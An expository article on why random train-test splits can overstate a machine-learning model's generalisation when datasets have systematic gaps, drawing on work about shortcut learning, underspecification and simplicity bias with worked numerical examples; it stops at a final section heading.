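# Why random train-test splits overstate generalisation when datasets have systematic gaps

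## What does a score on a random test split measure?

A random train-test split is the usual way to estimate how well a machine-learning model will do on examples not used to build it. A researcher shuffles a collection of examples, builds the model on one portion and scores it on the rest. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls this the "one simple trick" the field depends on. Machine learning has advanced mainly through competition over these scores.

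If the people who built a dataset left out some kinds of case, a random test split will leave them out too, so a model can score well while getting those cases wrong. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call these omissions "systematic gaps" and consider ordinary test scores misleading where they occur. A random split does still guarantee a good deal, which matters when judging this criticism.

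### Datasets, splits and decision rules

Building a model to decide whether a film review is positive or negative requires a labelled dataset, which is a large number of reviews, each paired with the correct answer (its label). For *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) collected 50,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where users write reviews and rate films from one to ten stars. They labelled reviews with four or fewer stars as negative and those with seven or more as positive, and left out reviews with five or six. They included equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and at most 30 reviews of any one film.

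A model for this task implements a decision rule, which assigns one of the two labels to every possible review. A very simple rule counts positive words such as "wonderful" and negative words such as "awful" and picks the label with the higher count. A neural network also implements a decision rule, but one too complicated for anyone to write out. The rule's decision boundary is where the label changes, so a small edit to a review near the boundary can change its label.

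Training is a search for a rule that fits the examples at hand, and fitting them is not much of an achievement in itself. A lookup table that stores all the training reviews with their labels fits perfectly and is useless on the next review. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares a student who has memorised the answers to past exam papers with one who has picked up the patterns in them. On recycled questions the memoriser wins; on fresh ones she may have nothing to offer. Neural networks are flexible enough to fit even arbitrary labels, so their error on the training examples proves little, and researchers keep some examples back. Suppose that someone shuffles the 50,000 reviews, trains a model on 40,000 of them and tests it on the other 10,000. (Maas and colleagues in fact divided theirs in half, with no film on both sides, for a reason that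 has to do with near-duplicates.)

### The i.i.d. assumption

We can use 10,000 reviews to draw conclusions about other reviews only if we make an assumption that connects them. The standard assumption is that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same probability distribution, called the dataset distribution, and that no draw influences another. For the IMDb collection, this distribution consists of reviews by IMDb users with a clear verdict, half of them favourable, and a five-star review has probability zero. A random split makes the training and test portions alike because chance alone determines which portion each review goes into.

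Real collections only approximate this assumption. The cap of 30 reviews per film, for example, violates it slightly, since a 31st review of the same film cannot be included. *Which distribution were you sampled from?* (2024) raises a more basic objection. It argues that true data-generating distributions do not exist, that assuming one is especially problematic in social settings, and that learning theory can work with finite populations instead. On that view, the dataset distribution is shorthand for a finite pool of reviews from which the collectors could have drawn. This changes little here, because the inequality used below also holds for random draws without replacement from a finite pool.

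### What the split guarantees

Call the decision rule f, and suppose its builders settle on it before anyone looks at the test set. Two quantities matter:

- the dataset error, E_D(f), is the probability that f mislabels a fresh draw from the dataset distribution;
- the measured error, Ê(f), is the share of the n test examples that f mislabels.

Accuracy is one minus error in both cases. Nobody can observe the dataset error directly, but the measured error is an unbiased estimate of it. The measured error is the average of n scores, one for each test example, where a score is 1 if f gets the example wrong and 0 if f gets it right. Since f does not depend on the test examples, and each of them is drawn from the dataset distribution, the expected value of each score is E_D(f), and so is the expected value of their average. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* points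 out that this is the same problem as estimating the average height of a population from a sample.

A particular test set can still be lucky or unlucky. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how much luck there can be:

P( |Ê(f) − E_D(f)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With n = 10,000, that is √(3.689 / 20,000), or 0.0136. So if the model labels 90% of the 10,000 test reviews correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on the dataset distribution is about 88.6% to 91.4%. Intervals computed this way miss the true accuracy for at most one test set in twenty.

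This figure is cautious because the inequality has to hold for any error rate. The usual normal approximation is tighter, with a standard deviation for the measured error of √(E_D(1 − E_D)/n). For 10,000 examples, that is at most 0.5 percentage points, and 0.3 points for a model with a 10% error rate. In both cases the uncertainty is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many test examples.

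The inequality does not depend on the number of parameters in the model, the training method or the length of the reviews, so it applies equally to the word-counting rule and to an enormous neural network. It is much harder to guarantee in advance that a good fit to the training data will carry over to new data. According to Dive into Deep Learning, such a guarantee might require trillions of examples for a deep network, so practitioners mostly rely on test sets instead.

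*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out the conditions under which a test score is a valid measurement of a model's expected error on a distribution. The test data must be independent of the model, they must be i.i.d. draws from that distribution, and there must be enough of them. A broader conclusion, such as that the model can classify images in general, needs further assumptions about how the dataset relates to the task.

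### Two sources of error

The target distribution of a review classifier f is the range of reviews that its builders want it to label correctly. E_T(f) is the probability that f mislabels a review drawn from this distribution. The target depends on the classifier's purpose. A company that wants to sort whatever its customers write has a different target from a researcher who wants to know whether a model can recognise a favourable opinion at all.

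The amount by which the test understates the error on the target distribution splits into two parts:

E_T(f) − Ê(f) = [E_T(f) − E_D(f)] + [E_D(f) − Ê(f)]

The equation is always true because the dataset error is added once and subtracted once. The second bracket is sampling error, which Hoeffding's inequality bounds. The first bracket depends only on the decision rule and the two distributions, so a larger test set has no effect on it.

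Recht, Roelofs and colleagues used a similar decomposition in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which compares scores on the original test sets of two image benchmarks with scores on new ones they built. They call the term corresponding to the first bracket the distribution gap, and note that it is "not influenced by random effects".

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a fifth of the reviews in the target distribution have five or six stars, with five counted as negative and six as positive, and that the rest resemble the IMDb collection. A model mislabels 10% of the IMDb-like reviews and 40% of the five- and six-star ones. Its dataset error is 10%, while its target error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. The first bracket is therefore six percentage points, however many reviews the test set contains.

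| Test reviews | Sampling error, 95% bound | Target error minus dataset error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 6 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 6 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 points | 6 points |

With 100 test reviews, sampling error could hide the difference. A million reviews would give the researcher a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity, and the narrow confidence interval would not reveal the problem.

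More generally, suppose a share g of the target distribution is missing from the dataset and the rest follows the dataset distribution. Then the first bracket equals g × (error on the missing cases − dataset error). The test set contains none of the missing cases, so its results are compatible with any error on them from 0% to 100%. If g is one fifth and the dataset error is 10%, the target error could be anywhere from 8% to 28%.

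An omission inflates a score only if the model does worse on the omitted cases. If the model handles lukewarm reviews as well as the others, the first bracket is zero, and if it handles them better, the score is too low. If the target distribution is the same as the dataset distribution, the first bracket is zero for every model and the random split measures exactly what we want to know. The argument that random splits overstate generalisation therefore depends on a further premise, that models tend to do worse on what the dataset omits. Rules that do well on the dataset distribution but fail on the task it was meant to test are called shortcuts, and why a gap would let them score well is a separate question.

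### Systematic gaps and other causes of inflated scores

A systematic gap is a kind of case that the collection process omits or under-samples relative to the target distribution, however many examples it collects. Gaps due to chance become less likely as the sample grows. If one review in a thousand is sarcastic, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing none, but a sample of 25,000 is almost certain to contain some. The IMDb collection, however large, will never contain reviews rated five out of ten, because the collectors' rule excludes them.

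Because the definition of a gap refers to the target, the same omission can be a gap for one purpose and harmless for another. Maas and colleagues deliberately left out neutral reviews, following earlier work on telling clearly positive texts from clearly negative ones. The omission leaves no gap for that task, but it leaves a large one for the company with the customer reviews.

Few gaps are documented. Gardner and colleagues attribute them to the habits of the people who write or label the examples, to repeated patterns, and to the choice of texts given to annotators. They also concede that a gap is hard to define exactly for language. In a two-dimensional drawing, a gap is a visible empty region, but reviews do not lie on a plane, and Gardner and colleagues do not expect even experts to find every gap by intuition. So in practice g is usually unknown, and so is the full list of what it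 covers.

Three other problems can also make a model look better than it is, and they call for different remedies.

A model overfits when it fits the training examples more closely than the distribution they came from. Overfitting inflates the score on the training set, and a random split is a good way to detect it, as the lookup table's failure on new reviews shows.

Repeated tuning on one test set undermines the guarantee, which requires a model independent of the test data. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes how competitors who adjust their models after every look at a leaderboard can raise their scores without improving true performance. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a method that prevents this by releasing very little information about the test set at each look. How much harm reuse does on real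 benchmarks such as ImageNet is an empirical question.

When near-duplicates fall on both sides of a split, a model can score well on them by memorising training examples. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, two standard image datasets, had duplicates, most of them in the training set. When they replaced these with new images, error rates rose by an average of 0.41 and 2.73 percentage points, respectively. Reviews of the same film can cause a similar problem. In random splits of an older collection of 2,000 reviews, Maas and colleagues found that about half of the test reviews had a training review of the same film with the same label, so a model could do well by associating a character's name with a label. They therefore used different films in their own training and test sets.

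A researcher can deal with all three problems without deciding what the target distribution is, by holding out data, drawing a fresh test set in the same way as the first, and keeping related examples on the same side of the split. None of these steps reveals or fills a systematic gap. A fresh sample of IMDb reviews gathered under the same rules would again contain no reviews rated five out of ten, and a researcher would notice their absence only if they already knew from another source that people write them.

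## How does a gap in the data let a simple rule pass?

Gardner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drawing of points in a plane. Each point's position represents an input and its class represents the label. In the full distribution, only a complex boundary separates the two classes accurately. When they sample the same distribution with gaps that leave whole regions empty, a much simpler boundary separates the remaining points. A random split of those points puts training and test points in the same regions, so the simple boundary scores well on both sets. Its errors in the empty regions go undetected because no test points lie there.

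A random split necessarily copies the gaps into the test set, and two rules that disagree only where there are no test points must get identical scores. But the argument also assumes that the task is too hard for a simple rule and that the gaps lie where the simple rule goes wrong, and both assumptions need evidence. The drawing shows only that a simple boundary can do well on the remaining data, and the complex boundary does just as well. Which one a trained model learns depends on simplicity bias, the tendency of learning algorithms to prefer simple rules among those that fit.

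Gardner and colleagues point to a gap in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In both the training and test sets, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" often appear in contradiction examples but almost never in entailment examples. A sentence containing "cat" can still be entailed, as when "a kitten is on the sofa" entails "a cat is on the sofa". But SNLI has hardly any pairs like that, so a rule that rejects entailment whenever "cat" appears is almost always right. DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, has a similar weakness. Its questions about the order of events typically follow the order of the paragraph, so a model can often answer them without working out when anything happened.

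### An example with negated reviews

Suppose a review's label depends on whether its key word is positive or negative and whether the reviewer negates that word. Negated reviews make up 4% of the dataset but half of the target distribution.

| Key phrase | Correct label | Label if we ignore negation | Share of dataset | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | positive | positive | 48% | 25% |
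| "bad" | negative | negative | 48% | 25% |
| "not good" | negative | positive | 2% | 25% |
| "not bad" | positive | negative | 2% | 25% |

A rule that looks only at the key word gets every plain review right and every negated one wrong. It therefore scores 96% on a random split and 50% on the target, which is no better than chance. A second model that is right 95% of the time on plain and negated reviews alike scores 95% on both distributions. It is one point behind the key-word rule on the random split, although it is 45 points ahead on the target.

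A larger test set makes the wrong ranking more likely. With 1,000 test reviews, the second model would come out ahead by luck about one time in eight. With 10,000, that would happen about one time in 3,000.

The reversal depends on the share of negated reviews. The key-word rule's accuracy is 100% minus that share, so it drops below 95% once the share passes 5%. If 6% of the dataset were negated, the random split would rank the two models correctly, but the key-word rule's score of 94% would still greatly overstate how well it generalises. The example also assumes the rule and does not show that training would produce it. A training set of 40,000 reviews would include about 1,600 negated ones, which a flexible network could learn from. In Gardner and colleagues' drawing, by contrast, the gaps are empty, so nothing in the training data favours the complex boundary.

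Film reviews show a milder version of the same pattern. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, ran an automatic detector over eight datasets to find words such as "not", "never" and "impossible". In SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, 16.0% of the sentences contained a negation, compared with 22.6% to 29.9% in general English. They then read the 263 negated sentences in SST-2's validation set and judged that removing the negation would leave the correct label unchanged in 63% of them. A rule that ignored negation would therefore lose no accuracy on most of these sentences.

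Hossain and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a neural language model, on each dataset and scored it with F1, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1. On SST-2 the model scored 0.93 on sentences with negation, only slightly below its 0.94 on sentences without it. But among the sentences with negation, it scored 0.86 where the negation affected the label and 0.95 where it did not. The model had clearly learned something about negation, since a rule that ignored it would have got every sentence wrong where it affected the label. On QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a text answers a question, the model scored 0.67 where negation affected the label and 0.92 where it did not.

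The share of negations that a model could safely ignore poorly predicted how much it struggled with the others. In a dataset of paraphrased questions, 97% of the negations made no difference to the answer, compared with 45% in a set of common-sense quiz questions. Yet the model's results on the negations that did matter were lower by similar amounts, 21% and 24% respectively.

### The size of the overstatement

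Let p be the gap's share of the dataset distribution and q its share of the target distribution. Let e_in be the model's error rate inside the gap and e_out its error rate outside. Assume that cases within each region are otherwise alike, so that these two error rates are the same in both distributions. Then the dataset error and the target error are

E_D = p × e_in + (1 − p) × e_out

E_T = q × e_in + (1 − q) × e_out

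and subtracting the first from the second gives the overstatement:

E_T − E_D = (q − p)(e_in − e_out)

For the key-word rule this is (0.50 − 0.04) × (1 − 0), or 46 percentage points, which is the fall from 96% to 50%. For the second model it is 0.46 × (0.05 − 0.05), or zero.

As with cases missing altogether, the overstatement is zero if p = q or e_in = e_out, and negative if the model does better inside the gap. It may be modest with real error rates. For example, if we treat RoBERTa's F1 scores on SST-2 as accuracies, the error is about 14% on sentences where a negation matters and 6% on sentences without one. If such negations were ten percentage points more common in the target data, the error would rise by less than one point.

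*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) proves the same formula and extends it to any number of groups. When the mixture of groups changes, the average error changes by at most half the sum of the absolute changes in the groups' shares, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest group error.

The paper also gives a reason to expect the formula's two factors to grow together. It considers a feature that matches the label in one group and is its opposite in the other, as the key word's sentiment does in plain and negated reviews. If the first group makes up a share ρ of the data and the labels are balanced, the correlation between feature and label is 2ρ − 1, which is 0.92 in the example dataset and zero in the target. The paper proves that, for the rule with the lowest average error in a fixed family,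 the error on the smaller group minus the error on the larger one never decreases as ρ rises. Under-sampling a group therefore widens the difference between q and p, and it can also make the model worse on that group relative to the rest. But if the family includes a rule that classifies both groups perfectly, the best rule makes no mistakes on either.

When p is small but not zero, the test set still contains evidence about the gap. About 400 of 10,000 test reviews would be negated, and scoring them separately would show that the key-word rule gets every one wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, 400 reviews are enough to estimate the error inside the gap to within 6.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. Given a value for q, the researcher could then estimate the target error from the original test set. But someone would have to suspect negation first, because the overall score of 96% doesn't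 show which reviews the rule gets wrong.

When p = 0, the formula reduces to the earlier one for missing cases, and examining the test set more closely does not help, because none of its examples provide information about e_in. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, note that a model's error on a given input is well defined under a distribution only if that input can occur there. They suggest that unseen kinds of case may require collecting and labelling new data. *No Free Delivery Service* goes further, arguing that in widely considered settings where researchers gather data passively from complex social systems, validation on held-out data is invalid whatever method one uses to estimate the error.

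The assumption that cases are "otherwise alike" can fail, as Cai and colleagues show with a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. The model was built on data from West Virginia, and it is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland may have more people of kinds that are rare in West Virginia, which is what the formula describes. But people with the same recorded characteristics may also be more likely to have a job in one state than in the other, and changing the share of each kind of person can't represent that difference.

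Cai and colleagues separate these causes by comparing the two states on the characteristics they share. They divide the fall in performance into three parts: familiar but difficult cases become more common, the same inputs go with different outcomes, and some cases are new or nearly new to the model. A review classifier could have the same problem, since "not bad" might be high praise on one website and a polite complaint on another. Counting the negated reviews correctly would not reveal this difference.

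### Stars, moons and the taxonomy of rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers changed the layout so that position no longer indicated the shape, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were and not what they looked like.

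In this experiment p is zero, because the training data contain no star at the top left. If both shapes appear equally often in all four corners of the target images, half of those images lie in the gap, where a position rule is always wrong. The formula then gives an error of 50%, the same as guessing.

At least three rules fit the original images equally well. A classifier could use shape, position or the number of white pixels, which is lower for the moons because they are smaller than the stars. Geirhos and colleagues place rules like these in a taxonomy with four levels, each a subset of the one before.

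| Decision rules that | Example that gets no further |
|---|---|
| exist at all | "star" if the image has any white pixel |
| fit the training images | a lookup table of the training images |
| also fit test images from a random split | "star" if the object is at the top right or bottom left |
| also work when position and size change | none: classifying by shape passes every test |

A random split can expose the lookup table but not the position rule. To expose the position rule, a researcher needs test images that differ systematically from the training data, and how they should differ depends on the rule being tested. For example, varying the size of the objects would make the pixel-count rule fail but would not affect the position rule.

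Whether a network learns the position rule also depends on its design. Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network, in which each pixel has its own connections. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut. The position rule was easier for the fully connected network to learn than shape, but it is not simple in the everyday sense. It pairs diagonally opposite corners, so no single straight line divides the stars' positions from the moons'.

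The network could not have learned from its training images that it should classify by shape, because position predicted the labels equally well. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people usually have clear expectations about it. If someone wanted to sort pictures by layout, position would be the intended solution and shape would be the shortcut.

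### Which target distribution matters?

The argument's weakest premise is its choice of target. The review example assumes that q is one half, without any measurement to support it. Suppose instead that the model is for a company whose customers use negation in 4% of their reviews, as in the dataset. Then p = q, the key-word rule will be right on 96% of those reviews, and the company should prefer it to the model that is right on 95%. In this case, the random split gives both the correct score and the correct ranking.

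The value of one half is used to test a different question, whether a model can combine a key word with a negation. That ability has no natural frequency, so the evaluator has to choose the value. Half is sensible because it makes the key word useless on its own, but an evaluator could also defend 30% or 70%, and the key-word rule would then score 70% or 30% respectively. The rule can't combine the key word with a negation at any of these values, but the size of the overstatement depends on which one the evaluator chooses.

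Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then make a reasonable guess based on that hospital's pneumonia rate. For further patients from the original hospitals, these guesses would be about as accurate as the test suggested, but a doctor would still learn little from them about what was in a patient's lungs.

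Psychologists would call the doctor's complaint a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. An intelligence test, for example, can give consistent scores without measuring intelligence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, applies this distinction to benchmarks, which can give the same score every time and still systematically leave out parts of the ability they are named for. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) asks whether solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad captures all the components of reasoning and only those. A benchmark with a gap doesn't capture all of them. If it has an artifact, a correlation between a simple feature and the label that comes from how people collected the data, something other than reasoning can raise the score.

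Freiesleben and Zezulka break the move from score to ability into separate inferences. For the image benchmark ImageNet, the first goes from the error on the test images to the expected error on ImageNet-like images. A second extends the result to other image-classification benchmarks, and a third to image classification in general. Each inference needs its own evidence, and the conclusion can fail if any one of them fails. On this account, a random split properly supports the first inference, but people overstate generalisation when they use its result to support the others.

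For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks for large language models. Of the benchmark papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity. Test items were often chosen for convenience. 12.3% of the benchmarks relied entirely on readily accessible datasets, and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 17.1% defined a space of possible tasks and drew at least some items from it at random.

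Bean and colleagues use the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. If a benchmark reuses the questions, problems with awkward numbers are a systematic gap with p = 0, and we can't predict from a high score how a model will do on them. This doesn't matter for forecasting results in the next AIME. Whether it matters for measuring mathematical reasoning depends on whether handling large numbers counts as part of that ability, which can't be decided from any dataset.

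Random splits are easiest to defend when the goal is to handle whatever users will send, but even that target can be hard to define. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that naturally occurring questions usually come from users of a particular product, who ask what they believe it can answer. If a review site's customers learned that its classifier misread "not bad", some might stop writing it. The share of reviews containing negation would then partly reflect the model's weakness.

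Bowman and Dahl nevertheless defend random splits. They distinguish a task, the language skill we want a model to demonstrate, from a benchmark, a specific dataset and metric meant to measure it, and concede that there is no general way to prove that the two match. They propose building better datasets that cover the full range of language used in the relevant setting and on which a model can't reach near-human scores without the skills being tested. A random split of such a dataset would be a fair test because p would be close to q for every kind of case that matters. They accept Gardner and colleagues' diagnosis but make whoever collects the data responsible for fixing the problem.

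An evaluator who chooses the gap after seeing a model's errors, and then sets q to one, can give any imperfect model a score of zero. Even a model with a single test error would fail completely on a benchmark built entirely from its own mistakes, and that score would be little evidence of its skill. A claim that a random split overstates generalisation therefore needs a target that someone could justify from the task or the intended use before seeing what the model gets wrong.

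## Why do learning algorithms settle on the simple rule?

If several rules get the same score on a random split, the score can't explain which one a trained network learns. Chance is part of the explanation. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same distribution.

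They illustrate this with a simulated epidemic. In a standard model of infectious disease, the course of an epidemic depends on the transmission rate, β, and the number of days a person stays infectious, D. Infections initially grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can be used to estimate this difference but not β and D separately. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days. At the peak, about 30% of the population would be infectious under the first pair and less than 5% under the second. Both pairs fit the early weeks equally well, and the fitting procedure's starting values determine which pair it returns.

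### Retraining with a different random seed

To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the network's starting weights. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The spread was much smaller for some other distortions, such as changes in brightness (0.3 points). A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy under any of the distortions.

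Another of their case studies used BERT, a language model. The researchers trained BERT from scratch five times and adapted each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are, again changing only the seeds. All 100 models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and human ratings. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and by how much, and did the same for other occupations. The correlation between these differences and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. So how much a model relied on gender stereotypes depended partly on its seed, and its test score was a poor guide to this.

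D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failures, in which the most accurate rule on the dataset distribution is itself a shortcut. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks could reflect information that the rest of the image did not contain, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. We would expect every retrained copy to have the same defect. In an underspecified problem, a good rule may score as well as a shortcut, but training is not guaranteed to find it.

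Chance can explain the differences between the copies but not the errors they share. All 50 image classifiers did badly on pixelated images, and the differences between them were small compared with the average fall of 56 points. Some of that fall may be unavoidable, because pixelation destroys detail. But if training consistently favours one kind of rule, all the copies will also share the weaknesses of that kind.

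### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested for such a preference with images that each joined a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset to a photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in the first class paired a zero with a car, and every image in the second paired a one with a truck, so a network could classify the images by looking at either half. The photographs are harder to classify, but a network trained on them alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

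Networks of four different designs classified every two-part test image correctly. To find out which half the networks were using, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test image with the same half of another image chosen at random. Accuracy did not change when they replaced the photographs but fell to chance when they replaced the digits, so the networks had relied on the digits alone. The random split could not have revealed this, because the dataset paired every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck.

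Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify examples as accurately as that feature allows. If all the positive examples lie to the right of zero on a number line and all the negative ones to the left, one cut separates them. If the two classes alternate in five bands, separating them takes four cuts. In one artificial dataset, each of 250 features predicted the label perfectly, but the networks used only the one that was simpler than the rest.

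The preference can be strong enough to lower the score on a random split. In another artificial dataset, the simplest feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each of the others predicted it perfectly. The networks easily learned the perfect features when the researchers removed the simple one. With the simple feature present, they relied on it and got about 95% of the test examples right, even after an extensive search for better training settings. That score was accurate, but nobody could tell from it that 100% was achievable. Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to show the effect clearly, and they only conjecture that it is similarly strong elsewhere.

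Their measure of simplicity is also hard to apply outside such datasets. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several alternatives, including how few parameters a model needs to learn a feature and how easily one can read the feature off an untrained network. These measures probably agree in most cases, but they can disagree. The network that sorted stars from moons by position had learned a rule that no single straight line could express.

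### Making networks use the other half

Later researchers have trained networks to use the photographs too, which shows that the networks were capable of it. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) does this by adding a term to the training objective, and tests the method on a version of the images with ten classes. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a set of models together and penalises them for being sensitive to the same changes in the input.

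Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, refined that method and tested it on images with four tiles, showing a digit, a vehicle, an item of clothing and a house number. During training, each tile predicted the label. In each of four test sets, only one tile still did.

| Informative tile | Standard training | Best of eight models trained to differ | Training on that tile's test conditions |
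|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | 50.0% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | about 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | 50.0% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Between them, the eight models learned to use nearly all the information in the tiles. But the researchers picked the best model for each tile by its results on that tile's test set. A random split of the original images would not have helped them choose, and would probably have favoured the digit model, since digits are the easiest tile to classify. The method also used unlabelled images that included new combinations of tiles. Someone who wants a vehicle classifier has to supply information from outside the training set, because the training labels fit all four interpretations of the task.

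It is unclear how far such methods extend beyond simple images. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) got networks to extract more information from the photographs in the digit-and-photograph task. In language modelling, however, several methods for making models differ did no better on unfamiliar text than combining ordinary models trained with different random seeds.

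### How many bits does a rule cost?

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when a network will move from a simple rule to a more complex one. It builds on the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as data compression. If someone already has the inputs of N training examples, you could send them the labels by sending a rule that predicts the labels, followed by whatever they need to correct its predictions. The best rule makes the whole message shortest.

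A rule that gives the correct label a probability P leaves −log₂ P bits to send for that label. That is 1 bit if the rule is guessing between two labels, 0.15 bits if P is 0.9, and nothing if the rule is certain and right. Some of this cost may be unavoidable because the labels themselves are noisy. What matters for comparing rules is the excess, meaning the average number of bits per label beyond what the best possible predictor would need. Leaving out the unavoidable part, which is the same for every rule, the expected cost is

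total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × excess bits per label

The first term is fixed and the second grows with the dataset. Let the simple rule take L_s bits to describe and have an excess of d_s bits per label, and let the complex rule have L_c and d_c. The costs are equal when L_s + N d_s = L_c + N d_c. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = (L_c − L_s) / (d_s − d_c)

Suppose the simple rule takes 2,000 bits to describe and the complex rule 10,000, and that their excess code lengths are 0.10 and 0.02 bits per label. Then N* = 8,000 / 0.08 = 100,000. The simple rule gives the shorter total description until the training set reaches 100,000 examples, after which the complex rule does.

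| Training examples | Simple rule | Complex rule | Simple rule if the gap is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 bits | 10,200 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 100,000 | 12,000 bits | 12,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 102,000 bits | 30,000 bits | 2,000 bits |

The last column shows what happens if the dataset contains none of the cases that the simple rule gets wrong. The simple rule then needs no extra bits, so its total stays at 2,000 bits, while the complex rule still needs at least 10,000. Adding more data from the same distribution would never lead to a switch to the complex rule.

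Suppose a rule judges a review by its key word, ignores negation, and gives its chosen label a probability equal to its accuracy. If the gap is only partial and 4% of reviews are negated, this rule needs 0.24 more bits per review than one that handles negation perfectly. If the second rule takes 8,000 more bits to describe, the formula favours it only above about 33,000 reviews. That threshold rises to about 99,000 reviews if 1% are negated and about 700,000 if 0.1% are. The training sets at these three thresholds would contain roughly 1,300, 1,000 and 700 negated reviews. On this account, the choice of rule therefore depends mostly on how many counterexamples the training set contains, and if they are rare, only a very large dataset will contain enough.

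### Why theory favours the shortcut

There is a well-known mathematical justification for preferring short rules, and it applies to shortcuts as well. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, consider a learner that always picks the shortest rule consistent with its training examples. If that rule takes L bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on the dataset distribution is at most

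(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N

With 100,000 training examples and 95% confidence, this gives a maximum error of 1.4% for a rule of 2,000 bits and 6.9% for one of 10,000 bits. If the short rule is a shortcut and the long one is the rule we wanted, the shortcut has the stronger guarantee. That guarantee is correct, but it applies only to data from the same distribution as the dataset, as does accuracy measured on a random split.

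Yang and colleagues give the example of recognising strings that consist of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. Among strings of up to four characters, only 01 and 0011 qualify. For a learner trained on all of these short strings, a rule that lists those two may be simpler than one that describes how to count, and the learner will then reject 000111.

They also trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions step by step. The models were nearly perfect on new expressions when the working was at most as long as in training, but their accuracy fell sharply when it was longer. Accuracy fell much less for models given only the part of the problem they were currently solving. Hiding the rest of the working removed clues that a shortcut could use, such as an earlier value that happened to equal the final answer.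 This remedy requires knowing which information is irrelevant to the right answer.

### When more data favours the wrong rule

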